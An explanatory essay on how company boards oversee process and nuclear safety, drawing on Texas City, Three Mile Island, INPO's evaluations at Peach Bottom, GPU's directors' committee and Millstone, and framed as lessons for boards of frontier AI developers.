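# Board oversight of process and nuclear safety after industrial disasters, and what AI developers could take from it

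## What a board can do about major accidents, and how to tell whether it worked

Board oversight of process and nuclear safety is the work company directors do to prevent catastrophic accidents at refineries, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. It drew wide attention after two American accidents, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Investigators and companies then had to ask what directors, who do not work at the plant, should do about an accident that may happen once in a generation. The boards of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face a similar question.

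### The board's powers and their limits

Shareholders elect a board of directors, which may include company executives, to direct and oversee a company on their behalf. An independent director is not an executive and has no material tie to the company. The British term "non-executive director" is broader because it includes non-executives who have such a tie. Some countries split the work between a supervisory board of outsiders and a management board of executives.

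The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, lists a board's duties in its 2023 principles of corporate governance. Directors choose the chief executive and replace them if necessary. They set executive pay, review strategy and annual budgets, and oversee large investments. They also decide what kinds of risk the company will accept, and how much.

A board can use each of these powers on safety. It can pick a chief executive who has run hazardous plants, refuse a budget that puts off maintenance, or withhold a bonus after a serious leak. Risk limits are harder to use well, because a vague limit doesn't constrain anyone. BP's board had forbidden its chief executive to disregard the health, safety and environmental consequences of any action, which is close to a statement of good intentions. Directors could more easily check compliance with a specific rule, such as a hypothetical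 one that no safety-critical inspection may run more than 30 days late.

Directors do not run plants. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) describes how BP separated the board's role from management's. BP set up the panel after the Texas City accident, and the former US secretary of state James Baker chaired it. BP's board set goals, made broad policy and monitored the chief executive. It delegated all executive authority to him, and he delegated it through the head of a business segment and the head of refining to the managers of individual refineries, who were responsible for profit and loss as well as safety. A decision about a corroded pipe was therefore made several levels below the board.

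Directors still influence that decision through money and incentives. The OECD's *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012), written by experts from regulators, trade bodies and companies such as Shell and DuPont, advises senior leaders to examine personally how a proposed budget cut would affect safety, and to keep bonus schemes from rewarding production at safety's expense. Leaders can delegate these tasks but remain accountable for them. The advice covers chief executives and directors together, so it leaves open how closely directors should examine cuts. They need to ask about cuts to oversee the company, but assessing every one themselves would mean managing it.

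### Two kinds of committee

Boards do much of their monitoring in committees. A board safety committee is a group of directors who oversee safety on behalf of the full board. In a management safety review committee, managers or outside experts who are not directors review plant safety. People often confuse the two, partly because a management committee may have "board" in its name.

In 2006, five committees of BP's board, all made up entirely of outside directors, monitored different parts of the business. One of them covered safety along with other non-financial risks. Meanwhile Bob Malone, the new chairman of BP America, was forming three "advisory boards": one for heads of business units, one for representatives of company functions such as finance and safety, and one for about seven outside experts. Despite his title, Malone was an executive who reported to the group chief executive.

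Experts on a management committee may understand a reactor or a refinery far better than any director does. If the executive they advise ignores them, however, they have no vote on that executive's job, pay or budget. Directors have that vote, but even at a company with an excellent management committee, they may not know enough to see when to use it.

### Four layers of checking

By the time a safety problem reaches directors, three other groups should have had a chance to find it. For example, a relief valve lets out pressure before a vessel bursts. Operating staff and their supervisors test the valve on a schedule and repair it if it sticks. An internal oversight team, which works for the company but does not answer to the plant manager, samples the test records and looks for a growing backlog. An outside auditor comes less often but can compare the plant with others in the industry. The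 board reads all three groups' reports and asks why the backlog grew and whether last year's budget contributed.

These checks happen at different intervals. In *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, placed routine performance measures between frequent workplace inspections and infrequent formal audits. An audit every few years can miss a rapid decline. Auditors may also confirm that the right procedures exist without finding out whether they work. For example, an auditor could verify that a refinery has a valve-testing programme without learning that a third of the valves stick.

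Independence is a separate concern. Internal auditors know the plant, but their careers depend on the company they audit. The OECD considers it good practice for internal auditors to report to an independent committee of the board, which should also manage the relationship with the external auditor. That recommendation comes from financial control, but safety auditors face the same conflict. Baker and colleagues listed reliance on internal auditors as a weakness of BP's process safety audits. The US Department of Energy (2007) sent the Baker panel's findings to its contractors and told them they had faced conditions like those that preceded the Texas City explosion.

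Directors cannot review ten thousand inspection records, so someone has to summarize them, and the method determines what the board can see. Suppose a company has five refineries, four with 2% of their inspections overdue and one with 30%. The average is 7.6%, which hides the trouble at the fifth site. BP merged its refinery figures in roughly this way before they reached senior executives. The Health and Safety Executive suggested instead that a company-wide traffic light for inspections should turn red if any single site is red. In a large company the light will often be red, and directors will need the patience to ask about each case.

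### What the checkers measure

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants. It fails when, for example, a pipe corrodes until flammable liquid escapes and ignites. The fire may kill anyone nearby, including neighbours outside the fence. Personal safety means preventing accidents that usually injure one worker at a time, such as a fall from a ladder.

Personal and process hazards also need different protections. A machine guard, a harness or some training deals with most personal hazards, and the worker at risk usually has some control over the outcome. Process hazards require many safeguards at once, and no single worker can see all of them. Some are physical, such as alarms and pressure relief, and others are human, such as operating procedures and supervision.

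Personal safety is much easier to measure than process safety. American companies commonly report the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 employees work in a year. A refinery with 1,000 employees and eight recordable injuries has a rate of 0.8, whatever the condition of its pipes. Baker and colleagues concluded that a good system for personal safety does not ensure a good one for process safety, although they accepted that both kinds of accident mostly stem from faults in a site's safety systems. At BP's US refineries, injury rates had not predicted process safety performance.

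Indicators also differ in timing. Lagging indicators, such as the number of unplanned leaks of hazardous material in a year, measure harm or failure that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as the share of safety-critical equipment overdue for inspection, measure the condition of safeguards before an accident. They give earlier warning but are indirect, because a vessel can pass its inspection on time and still fail.

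The Health and Safety Executive therefore advised companies to pair leading and lagging indicators. For each important safeguard, managers first define success, for example that no critical equipment fails through wear. They then choose a lagging indicator that shows whether they achieved it, and leading indicators for the activities that success depends on. Senior managers, rather than the person who does the work, decide how far a leading indicator may fall below its target before it must be reported to them.

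The pairing also helps diagnose problems. If inspections are on schedule and equipment keeps failing from wear, the inspections are probably ineffective. If inspections are badly late and nothing has failed, the company is probably measuring something too remote from the real safeguard, according to the regulator. This second inference is open to some doubt, because luck would produce the same pattern.

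### How little an accident-free record proves

If a company reforms its board oversight and then goes five years without a major accident, that record is only weak evidence that the reform worked, as a hypothetical calculation shows.

If the company averages one major accident every 20 years, and accidents occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of going $T$ years without one is $e^{-T/20}$. If the reform halved the rate, to one every 40 years, the chance is $e^{-T/40}$. Dividing the second by the first gives $e^{T/40}$, which measures how strongly a clean record favours the view that the reform worked.

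| Accident-free company-years | Chance with no reform | Chance if reform halved the rate | Support for the halved rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 88% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 20 | 37% | 61% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 60 | 5% | 22% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 120 | 0.2% | 5% | 20 to 1 |

Five years without a major accident are likely whether or not the reform worked. An observer who started at 50% confidence that the reform had halved the accident rate should move to about 53%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1, a reasonable bar for strong evidence, takes $40 \ln 20$, or about 120, accident-free company-years. That could be one company for more than a century or a dozen companies for a decade.

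Even this is optimistic, because if the reform did halve the rate, there would be only a 5% chance of 120 company-years passing without an accident. Each accident halves the ratio, which cancels the evidence from about 28 clear years. A reform that halved the rate would therefore need about 390 company-years, on average, before the record favoured it by 20 to 1.

Even if a reform halves the rate of major accidents, the company still has a 12% chance of at least one in the first five years, against 22% with no reform. So an explosion three years after a board creates a safety committee also gives critics only fairly weak evidence that the committee was useless.

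Assuming a steady accident rate is also optimistic, because safeguards deteriorate when nobody attends to them, and the danger can rise while the record stays clean. Baker and colleagues warned that time without an accident may itself breed complacency. The OECD similarly observed that people in highly reliable organisations do not take ten years without an incident as a sign that the next one is far off. In the example above, an unreformed company has a 61% chance of going that long without one.

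### Where else to look for evidence

Accident counts alone are rarely enough to show whether a board practice works, so evidence also has to come from investigations, intermediate measures and comparisons between firms.

Investigators can trace what directors knew, what they asked and what management did next, none of which can be learned from accident rates. But investigations usually start from a disaster. The OECD experts who reviewed past accidents found recurring failures of leadership, including boards that did not monitor process safety indicators. Such inattention is a plausible cause of accidents, but to know how much it matters, we would also need to know how many companies with equally inattentive boards had no accident.

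Intermediate measures help because small failures are common. Suppose a company normally has 20 leaks a year and a reform halves the underlying rate. A single year with 10 leaks would favour the halved rate over the original one by about 21 to 1, which is as much support as 120 years without a major accident would provide.

A leak count helps a board judge the risk of an explosion only if leaks and explosions share causes. The Health and Safety Executive gave some reason to think they do, since chance often decides whether a failure ends in a minor leak or a catastrophe. Baker and colleagues were more cautious about forecasting from past events, because process accidents are infrequent and often have unrelated causes. They also thought BP's system probably led to underreporting of incidents and near misses. A falling leak count can mean fewer leaks or less reporting, and a board that ties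 bonuses to the count gives staff a reason not to report leaks.

Comparing firms provides company-years of data faster than studying any one firm. These comparisons mislead if the firms differ in the age of their plant or the hazards they handle, or if it is mainly well-run firms that adopt new board practices. Before-and-after comparisons have a further bias, because companies tend to reform just after a disaster. In the hypothetical case, 78% of such companies would have no major accident in the next five years even if their boards changed nothing, so a fair test needs similar companies that did not reform.

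## 1979 to 1989: Three Mile Island and the utilities' new oversight bodies

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel went on producing heat. A relief valve had opened to let off pressure and stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve, so the operators thought it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, believed the system was too full, and cut back the emergency water supply. About half the core melted, but the containment building held most of the radioactive material.

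Engineers at the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, which the industry set up to study the accident, counted roughly two dozen contributing factors. If almost any one of them had been slightly different, the reactor would have escaped damage. Selby, who ran the Michigan utility Consumers Power, concluded from that count in a late 1979 speech, *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, that a few important remedies should be done well. He feared that a long list of lesser ones would distract from them.

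### What the Kemeny Commission asked of the owner

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. The commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, published in October 1979, argued that nuclear power needs a very special kind of management and the support of many scientists and engineers. It found that General Public Utilities (GPU), the holding company that owned the plant through its subsidiaries, had given these needs too little attention. GPU and its subsidiaries also divided decisions among themselves.

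The commissioners criticized operator training just as harshly. According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, the plant's operators had scored above the national average on the licensing exams of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. But the exams put little weight on understanding how a reactor works, so the scores would have reassured an executive who checked them without showing that the operators had that understanding.

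The Kemeny Commission wanted the licence holder to be responsible for safe operation, including handling an accident. It also recommended that every nuclear utility have a separate safety group to evaluate procedures and operations regularly and to assess quality assurance. The group would report to "high-level management", and so to the executives whose decisions it might need to criticise. The recommendation gave directors no role in the group.

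### How INPO works

Utilities had already started to organise in April 1979, when the Edison Electric Institute, a trade association of power companies, prompted the creation of an oversight committee of eight senior utility executives. Another industry committee recommended an institute to improve how nuclear plants were run. W. S. Lee of Duke Power and A. J. Pfister of the Salt River Project led the group that set it up as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Selby expected it to employ about 200 people and to be fully operational in 1980. Its staff would set benchmarks for good operation, evaluate plants against them and accredit training organisations. Utilities would remain responsible for managing their plants.

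The best record of INPO's methods comes from Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania where they met resistance. Philadelphia Electric operated the plant and owned it with other utilities. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote privately to a committee of the company's directors, describing three years of dealings with the plant and attaching evaluators' notes. Austin, the utility's president and chief operating officer, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988), and it became public, although INPO normally kept this process confidential.

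An evaluation began with a visit by a team that included peer evaluators, who were experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team watched people work and compared what it saw with written performance objectives. One objective in December 1985 was that managers should monitor and assess station activities. The evaluator found that managers were not involved enough in daily monitoring and coaching, linked this to a similar finding from 1984, and recommended that they observe operations and maintenance often.

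Four days before the exit meeting, Pate sent the chief executive, James Everett, extracts from the notes with recurring problems marked in the margin. At the meeting, the team presented its findings to Everett and Austin. Pate asked to see the two men privately afterwards to discuss INPO's overall assessment, a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Peach Bottom got a 5, which INPO called "marginal".

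INPO kept some of its frankest criticism out of even the confidential report. After the previous evaluation, its staff had given the company a separate note of "subjective" concerns. The evaluators thought that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and that plant managers believed their superiors might overturn any strong action they took. A director would want to know this and would be unlikely to learn it from a table of indicators.

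After a low rating, INPO scheduled the next full evaluation earlier than usual and sent a small team in the meantime to check progress.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes an annual gathering of chief executives at which INPO's president showed the ratings of all the utilities by name. An executive with a low-rated plant sat among peers whose own businesses depended on his not having an accident. The book's title refers to that dependence. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that another serious accident at any American reactor could turn the public and the regulators against all of them.

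The last source of pressure was insurance. Selby had expected insurers to make participation in INPO a condition of improved cover, which would give utilities a good reason to join even though membership was nominally voluntary. By 1984, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insured Philadelphia Electric's reactors, went further and required the company to have INPO send the insurer every evaluation report on them. The insurer therefore received INPO's criticisms of Peach Bottom and had a financial interest in acting on them. Pate's chronology, in the letter that Austin forwarded, lists no action by the insurer before the NRC closed the plant.

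### Review boards, expert panels and committees of directors

INPO's ordinary procedure went no higher than the chief executive. Whether anything reached the outside directors depended on the utility's own arrangements. By the late 1980s, a utility could have several oversight bodies. The table describes four.

| Body | Members | Reported to or advised | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Review Board, Philadelphia Electric | Six employees and three outside consultants in 1988 | Head of the nuclear division, with copies to the chief executive | Conditions of the plant's licence |
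| Industry Panel, Philadelphia Electric | Five advisers from the industry | Senior management | Chief executive's request to INPO, April 1987 |
| Nuclear Safety and Compliance Committee, GPU Nuclear | Three outside directors | Board of GPU Nuclear | GPU's undertaking to the NRC; formed February 1984 |
| Nuclear Committee, Philadelphia Electric | Up to four non-employee directors, with outside advisers | Board of Philadelphia Electric | Company's restart plan, 1987–88 |

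The Nuclear Review Board was a management safety review committee. Peach Bottom's licence conditions required its members to have a degree in engineering or physical science and at least five years' technical experience, but they did not have to be directors. The board reviewed safety matters independently of the people running the reactors, but it answered to an executive. The Industry Panel could only advise. The last two bodies in the table were nuclear oversight committees, which were made up of directors.

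The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) made the same distinction. NRC staff checked the Nuclear Review Board against the agency's guidance and approved it. They concluded that the directors' committee "goes beyond NRC regulatory requirements", though they thought it useful for keeping the board of directors informed. Nine years after Three Mile Island, a utility could therefore satisfy the regulator without such a committee. GPU and Philadelphia Electric each set one up while trying to persuade the NRC to let them restart a reactor, so their choices are poor evidence of what other nuclear utilities did.

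### General Public Utilities

GPU began by reorganising its management. On 17 January 1980 its leaders announced a separate nuclear corporation, which GPU's internal memo *New Organization for Nuclear Activities* (1980) described as the end of a process begun the previous July. Putting nuclear work in a single company was an obvious response to the criticism that decision-making was divided. Philip Clark, who had come from the US Navy, joined four days after the announcement and later ran the new corporation. The American Nuclear Society's *Looking back at coverage of TMI* revisits an article in which he argued, five years after the accident, that a utility cannot delegate its responsibility for safety and that regulation does not reduce that responsibility.

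The new structure mattered to the NRC because GPU wanted to restart Unit 1, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which the agency had ordered to stay shut. The restart hearings covered GPU's chain of command, which Arnold (1980) defended on the company's behalf in *Licensee's Testimony of Mr. Robert C. Arnold*.

Doubts about GPU's managers continued after the reorganisation. The *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, a partisan source that links throughout to a local campaign group, reports that the NRC staff withdrew their support for GPU's management in May 1983. Their reasons included an operator's allegation that staff had falsified data on coolant leaks before the accident, and GPU's delay in reporting two critical management audits. The chronology also reports that on 7 November the Justice Department indicted Metropolitan Edison, the GPU subsidiary that had run the plant, over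 the leak data.

Three weeks later GPU's chairman, William Kuhns, told the NRC that he would restructure the board of GPU Nuclear. According to Clark (1984), the board would have an outside chairman and three other outside directors, and those three would form a Nuclear Safety and Compliance Committee with its own staff. The committee's reports would go to the board, the NRC and the public. The timing suggests that GPU created the committee largely to win back the regulator's confidence.

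Writing as the company's lawyer, Blake (1984) confirmed in *Notice to Commission, Appeal Board, Licensing Board and Parties* that every member came from outside, meaning that none of them worked for GPU. Neither Blake nor Clark mentioned a check for other ties to the company, so it is unclear whether the members met the stricter test for an independent director.

The committee was formed on 23 February 1984, with R. V. Laney as chair. It hired seven staff through a contractor, NUS Corporation, and stationed them at Three Mile Island and at Oyster Creek, GPU's plant in New Jersey. Few board committees have had observers working inside the plants they oversee. The staff attended planning meetings, watched training and followed maintenance, and reported their findings to the three directors without an executive summarising them first.

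GPU Nuclear's *Nuclear Safety and Compliance Committee Report No. 1* (1984) goes into considerable engineering detail. In one case, a loose nut had kept a valve that should have sealed the containment building from closing fully, and an operator and an engineer had both missed the problem. The directors on the committee accepted management's explanation of human error but objected that the repair had taken 20 days. They also worried about pipes for radioactive liquid that connected Unit 1 to the wrecked Unit 2. Staff checked that the valves on these pipes were closed by looking for pulled fuses and disconnected air lines, neither of which proves a valve's actual position. The misleading light of 1979 had the same weakness. The committee suggested a physical barrier, such as a blank flange bolted across the pipe.

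After about three and a half months of reviews, the committee reported no violations and judged safety attitudes satisfactory. It had a reason to word criticism gently, because GPU was preparing to serve the report on the parties to the restart hearing, including GPU's opponents. An outsider cannot tell whether the mild verdict reflects the good order of the plants or the committee's caution.

The committee could investigate and recommend, but Clark and his managers still ran the reactors. Its strongest power was to make them respond to its reports. The board's chairman told Clark to reply to the first report early enough for the committee to assess his response in its next one. By October 1989, Clark was sending the NRC the committee's eleventh semiannual report (Clark, *Nuclear Safety & Compliance Committee*, 1989).

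In a later report, GPU Nuclear's *Nuclear Safety and Compliance Committee Semiannual Report Number 20* (1994), the directors noted that management had promised to issue a plan for reducing human error by January but issued it at the end of March. They also wrote that management had not fully addressed an earlier concern about iodine releases, and that their staff had pursued the matter with plant managers. By then, two of the three staff members at each site were GPU employees and the third was a contractor, though the directors still approved the staff's schedule and spending.

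GPU also had a General Office Review Board, whose meetings GPU Nuclear listed separately from those of the board of directors. Its name alone doesn't show that it was a committee of directors.

The *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC* records that the NRC endorsed GPU's management in July 1984 and voted four to one in May 1985 to restart Unit 1, which was running that October. The endorsement came before the committee's first report, so it cannot have been based on anything the directors found, though the promise of a committee may have influenced the NRC.

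### Peach Bottom

The executives at Peach Bottom had plenty of warning. INPO's evaluators told Everett and Austin about declining performance in January 1985. That June an NRC inspector saw a reactor operator who appeared to be asleep on duty. INPO gave the plant its lowest rating a year later, and the two executives reacted so defensively that Pate sent Everett a special letter about it. In June 1986 NRC staff criticised managers for focusing on compliance instead of the causes of problems, and in November the NRC's chairman raised his concerns privately with Everett. INPO raised the plant's rating to 4 that autumn after some improvements.

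On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut the plant down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The company had hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional. The engineers told management about the sleeping, and went to the NRC when that achieved nothing. The company's inquiry then produced allegations of sleeping or inattention against essentially every control-room operator. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

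Pate first briefed a committee of the company's directors on 28 August 1987, at their request. The chronology in the letter that Austin forwarded lists no earlier contact between INPO and the outside directors. Everett was both chairman and chief executive, so INPO had been warning the head of the board for more than two and a half years. If he did not pass the warnings on, the other directors had no regular way to get them from INPO.

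Pate told the directors that the company's recovery plan might well be enough to get the NRC's approval for a restart, but that any improvements were unlikely to last because the underlying fault lay at headquarters, where nothing fundamental had changed. Austin met him in September to dispute this, saying that a consulting firm had studied the matter in depth and traced the problems to the plant alone. The next day the firm's president told Pate that the problems started at headquarters and that he had made this clear to Everett and Austin weeks earlier. Pate saw the episode as another sign that senior managers could not face problems in their own organisation, though he did not accuse anyone of lying.

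The executives made the same case to the NRC's commissioners at a public meeting on 14 September. An NRC spokesman said the response from the commission's chairman, Lando Zech, was the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard him give (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). INPO moved the plant back to its lowest rating that month. In October the company announced a reorganisation, and Everett asked INPO's team why they were still telling him about problems when he had just reorganised.

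Philadelphia Electric's management argued that headquarters could hardly be at fault, because the company's newer plant, Limerick, was performing well. That argument could easily have persuaded a board. Pate replied that recently opened plants at utilities with older ones had all done well, because the utilities sent them their proven people. INPO could compare plants across the country, but directors who compared only their own two would have missed this pattern.

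Robert Harrison, who chaired the directors' committee, visited INPO in December with two colleagues, and Pate's letter followed on 11 January 1988. Pate called the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. He blamed a defensive culture that came from the top, and noted that the company had punished people at the plant while apparently holding nobody at headquarters to account. He said that giving the same managers new positions would change little. He wanted every director to have a copy of the letter, and asked Everett to share it with the plant's insurer, senior NRC officials and the plant's co-owners, which were all INPO members.

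Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but wrote that management accepted full responsibility for its inadequate response. In the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988), Everett promised to do everything in his power to support the new principles. According to the NRC, both men had retired by the end of March, and the senior vice president for nuclear power had moved to a construction project at Limerick. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert dates Austin's resignation to 3 February. Joseph Paquette became chairman and chief executive, and Corbin McNeill took charge of nuclear operations. The NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988) records that Paquette agreed with the regulator in April that the shutdown had been necessary.

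The change of leadership followed pressure from the plant's shutdown and the NRC, as well as from the directors and INPO. The plant had been idle for nearly a year, at a cost of $58 million in 1987 alone, and the NRC would not allow a restart without a better plan. The NRC staff later wrote that the company had needed "considerable prodding" from them and other outsiders before it responded fully. The directors' committee let INPO bypass the chief executive, but it is unknown how much Pate's letter influenced the committee's members.

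Pate also argued against too much oversight. The restart plan added inspectors on every shift, a larger role for the Nuclear Review Board, several new assessment programmes and outside experts to advise the directors' committee. He accepted that some of this was necessary, but thought that all of it together would signal that the company's leaders did not trust their line managers, and would weaken the accountability that the plant most needed. His example was the General Electric engineers, whose presence the operators resented and who had probably made the operators' behaviour worse. But those engineers also exposed that behaviour. Pate's warning applies better to reviewers who duplicate one another's work than to an observer who sees something that managers are ignoring.

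### The dispute over secrecy

Critics objected to INPO's confidentiality because it kept safety information from the people at risk. Peach Bottom had INPO's lowest possible rating 14 months before the shutdown, and its neighbours had no way of knowing. They could find some of the same criticism in the NRC's assessments, but not INPO's comparison with other plants. Most exceptions to the secrecy arose from legal and regulatory disputes. For example, GPU Nuclear gave INPO's 1983 evaluation of Three Mile Island's Unit 1 to the NRC appeal board and the other parties in the restart case.

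INPO's defenders replied that secrecy let plant staff talk more freely and evaluators write more bluntly, because they didn't expect their words to appear in a newspaper or in court. The documents give this some support. INPO's private notes on Peach Bottom are much harsher than the public report of GPU's directors, although the two concern different plants and Peach Bottom may have been worse.

However, secrecy did not make Philadelphia Electric's executives candid. In December 1987 the company refused to let INPO see the files of its internal investigation, and Austin gave way only after Pate insisted in a long telephone call. The files showed wider misconduct than managers had admitted to INPO. Pate's chronology also contains no INPO finding about sleeping operators before the shutdown, although INPO had carried out three full evaluations in the preceding 28 months.

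Rees thought INPO's private pressure worked partly because the NRC could close a plant. Peach Bottom fits that view. Ratings, letters and meetings had little lasting effect on Everett and Austin while its reactors were earning money, and the directors' committee heard from INPO only after the NRC had shut the reactors down.

The argument for candour is a reason to keep the reports from newspapers and courts, but not from a utility's own directors, who owe the company confidentiality and are responsible for judging its chief executive. Philadelphia Electric's new Nuclear Committee could meet the heads of both plants and the chairman of the Nuclear Review Board directly, so its members no longer had to rely on the chief executive for bad news.

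## 1990 to 2011: Nuclear oversight committees at work, and two plants where oversight failed

Philadelphia Electric's directors formed their Nuclear Committee during a crisis. Other large nuclear utilities later set up similar committees as permanent parts of their boards, though some were slow to do so. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company whose directors the US president appoints, had assigned nuclear safety to a committee that also handled executive pay. A separate board policy covered the use of independent nuclear advisers. TVA's *Minutes of Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2010) record that the directors replaced both arrangements with a dedicated Nuclear Oversight Committee in November 2010, 31 years after Three Mile Island. The new committee had two members, and its chair had become a director four weeks earlier.

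### What the charters require

Constellation inherited the largest American nuclear fleet from its former parent, Exelon. Its *Nuclear Oversight Committee Charter* (2025) lists 19 responsibilities. Duke Energy's *Operations and Nuclear Oversight Committee Charter* (2023) is shorter but covers more of the business. Entergy, another large operator, describes its committee in its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the document companies send shareholders before the annual vote on directors.

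| | Constellation | Duke Energy | Entergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | At least three | At least two | Five |
| Meetings | At least four a year | At least four a year | Five in 2025, plus meetings at plants and with INPO |
| Presence at plants | At least two meetings a year should be at a nuclear site | Meetings rotate among nuclear plants and headquarters | Directors are regularly invited to visit |
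| Scope | Nuclear plants | Nuclear plants and other regulated operations | Nuclear plants, other generation and the grid |

At Constellation, managers send the committee the trends in each plant's key indicators every month and must report significant incidents promptly. The committee must meet four times a year, so a director who spots a worsening trend might wait almost three months to question managers about it with the rest of the committee. The chair can call an extra meeting, but someone first has to recognise that the trend is serious.

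Directors also get views from outside the plant's chain of command. Constellation's committee has a written duty to review the results of major INPO and NRC inspections and to compare its plants with the rest of the industry. Duke's committee must hear about significant reports from external and internal reviewers at every regular meeting, and must periodically meet with INPO, the NRC and the company's Nuclear Safety Review Board.

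A Nuclear Safety Review Board is a management safety review committee whose members can include people with long careers at other utilities. According to Holtec International, a nuclear company, Edward Callan led the maintenance subcommittee of TVA's review board from 2022 to 2025 after serving as a vice president at Exelon and Constellation. Constellation's directors receive all the minutes of their own company's review boards and periodically meet the boards' members, so they can use some of that expertise without having it themselves.

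Plant visits let directors speak to staff directly instead of relying on summaries. Constellation's directors are supposed to observe conditions at the plants and ask about changes in unlikely but severe risks. The company has about a dozen nuclear sites, so directors who met at two different plants each year would need about six years to visit them all. The charter calls for other visits too, but sets no minimum number. Managers will usually know that directors are coming, and operators who sleep on duty are unlikely to do so in front of them.

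The charters are vaguest about private meetings with the head of internal oversight, which would be an easy way for directors to hear bad news that an executive is holding back. Constellation's committee periodically meets with the Nuclear Oversight Department, the company's internal inspectors, but the charter doesn't require other managers to leave the room. Duke's committee may exclude anyone from its meetings, so it could hold a private session, but it doesn't have to. A private session at every meeting would be safer, because nobody would have to ask for one and risk seeming to accuse someone.

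Both charters let the committee hire its own advisers and set their fees without management's approval, and Duke's committee may investigate anything it considers a concern. Neither charter provides for permanent staff like the observers GPU Nuclear's committee stationed inside the company's plants. An adviser hired for one question may answer it well, but the directors must first know to ask it.

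### Limited powers and uneven expertise

These committees mostly advise. Duke limits its committee to "review, observation and comment" and leaves management's authority unchanged. Constellation's committee can act for the board only on matters the board has delegated to it. Exelon's *Generation Oversight Committee Charter* went further by requiring the committee to approve major decisions about the governance of a nuclear joint venture, but this power concerned Exelon's rights as an owner and did not allow directors to order a repair.

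Other committees usually control budgets and executive pay. At Entergy, the finance committee oversees budgets and recommends capital projects, and two of its members also sit on the nuclear committee. The talent and compensation committee, which sets executive pay, shares one member with the nuclear committee. These shared members can object when a budget cut would reduce maintenance, or when a bonus would reward keeping a plant running despite a problem. Without such overlap, the directors who know most about the reactors have to persuade colleagues who know less.

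Neither Constellation's charter nor Duke's requires any member of the committee to have nuclear experience, but the companies often recruit people who have it. Admiral Kirkland Donald, who chairs Entergy's committee, used to head Naval Reactors, the organisation responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion. His successor there, Admiral John Richardson, has led Constellation's committee, according to Fintool's *John Richardson*, a profile on a financial data site. William Webster, a retired INPO executive, has been on Duke's board since 2016, according to Fintool's *William E. Webster, Jr*. Any non-management director of Duke may attend the committee's meetings, so he could take part in its discussions even without a seat on it.

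A board can also choose committee members from outside the nuclear industry. Constellation's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) named Alan Armstrong, the executive chairman of a natural gas pipeline company, as a new member of the nuclear committee. He soon resigned from the board, according to Constellation's *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2026). An outsider may ask basic questions that specialists have stopped asking, but a committee made up only of outsiders may not be able to judge the answers. A committee needs at least one member who has run reactors, and if its charter doesn't require one, the decision is left to whoever picks the directors.

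Several committees have also taken on wider duties. Entergy's took on general operations in October 2024, according to Fintool's *Kirkland H. Donald*. TVA has merged its nuclear committee into one covering all its power plants and transmission, according to its *Committees of the Board*. Two of that committee's four members, Art Graham and Mitch Graves, joined the board in January 2026 with two other new members. T&D World's *TVA Appoints Four New Members to its Board of Directors* (2026) reports that the four appointments restored the board's quorum. A broad committee can compare risks across the company, but it will have to divide its time between urgent problems, such as a storm that cuts off a city's power, and slower ones, such as a gradual decline at a reactor.

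### Millstone

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. The company was legally a trust, so it had trustees instead of directors. In 1992 a senior engineer, George Galatis, objected to how workers refuelled Unit 1. They moved the entire core into a storage pool each time, sometimes soon after shutdown. The safety analysis behind the plant's licence assumed that they would normally move about a third of the core, and would wait longer. Spent fuel keeps giving off heat, so a full core put more demand on the pool's cooling system than the analysis allowed for.

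Galatis pressed his managers for about three years and then petitioned the NRC in August 1995. NRC staff had known about the practice for years without stopping it. All three reactors had shut down by the end of March 1996, and stayed shut while the company and the NRC uncovered wider problems. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight, lists all three among the 11 American reactors then on the NRC's watch list of troubled plants.

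In September 1996, an NRC review group that had examined how Millstone treated staff who raised concerns reported that managers had not tolerated dissent or welcomed questions for at least several years. The next month the NRC ordered the company to bring in an independent body to oversee its handling of employees' concerns. In 1999 Northeast Utilities pleaded guilty to federal felonies, some involving false statements to the NRC about operator training. Directors who relied on the NRC's view of that training would therefore have relied partly on their own company's false statements.

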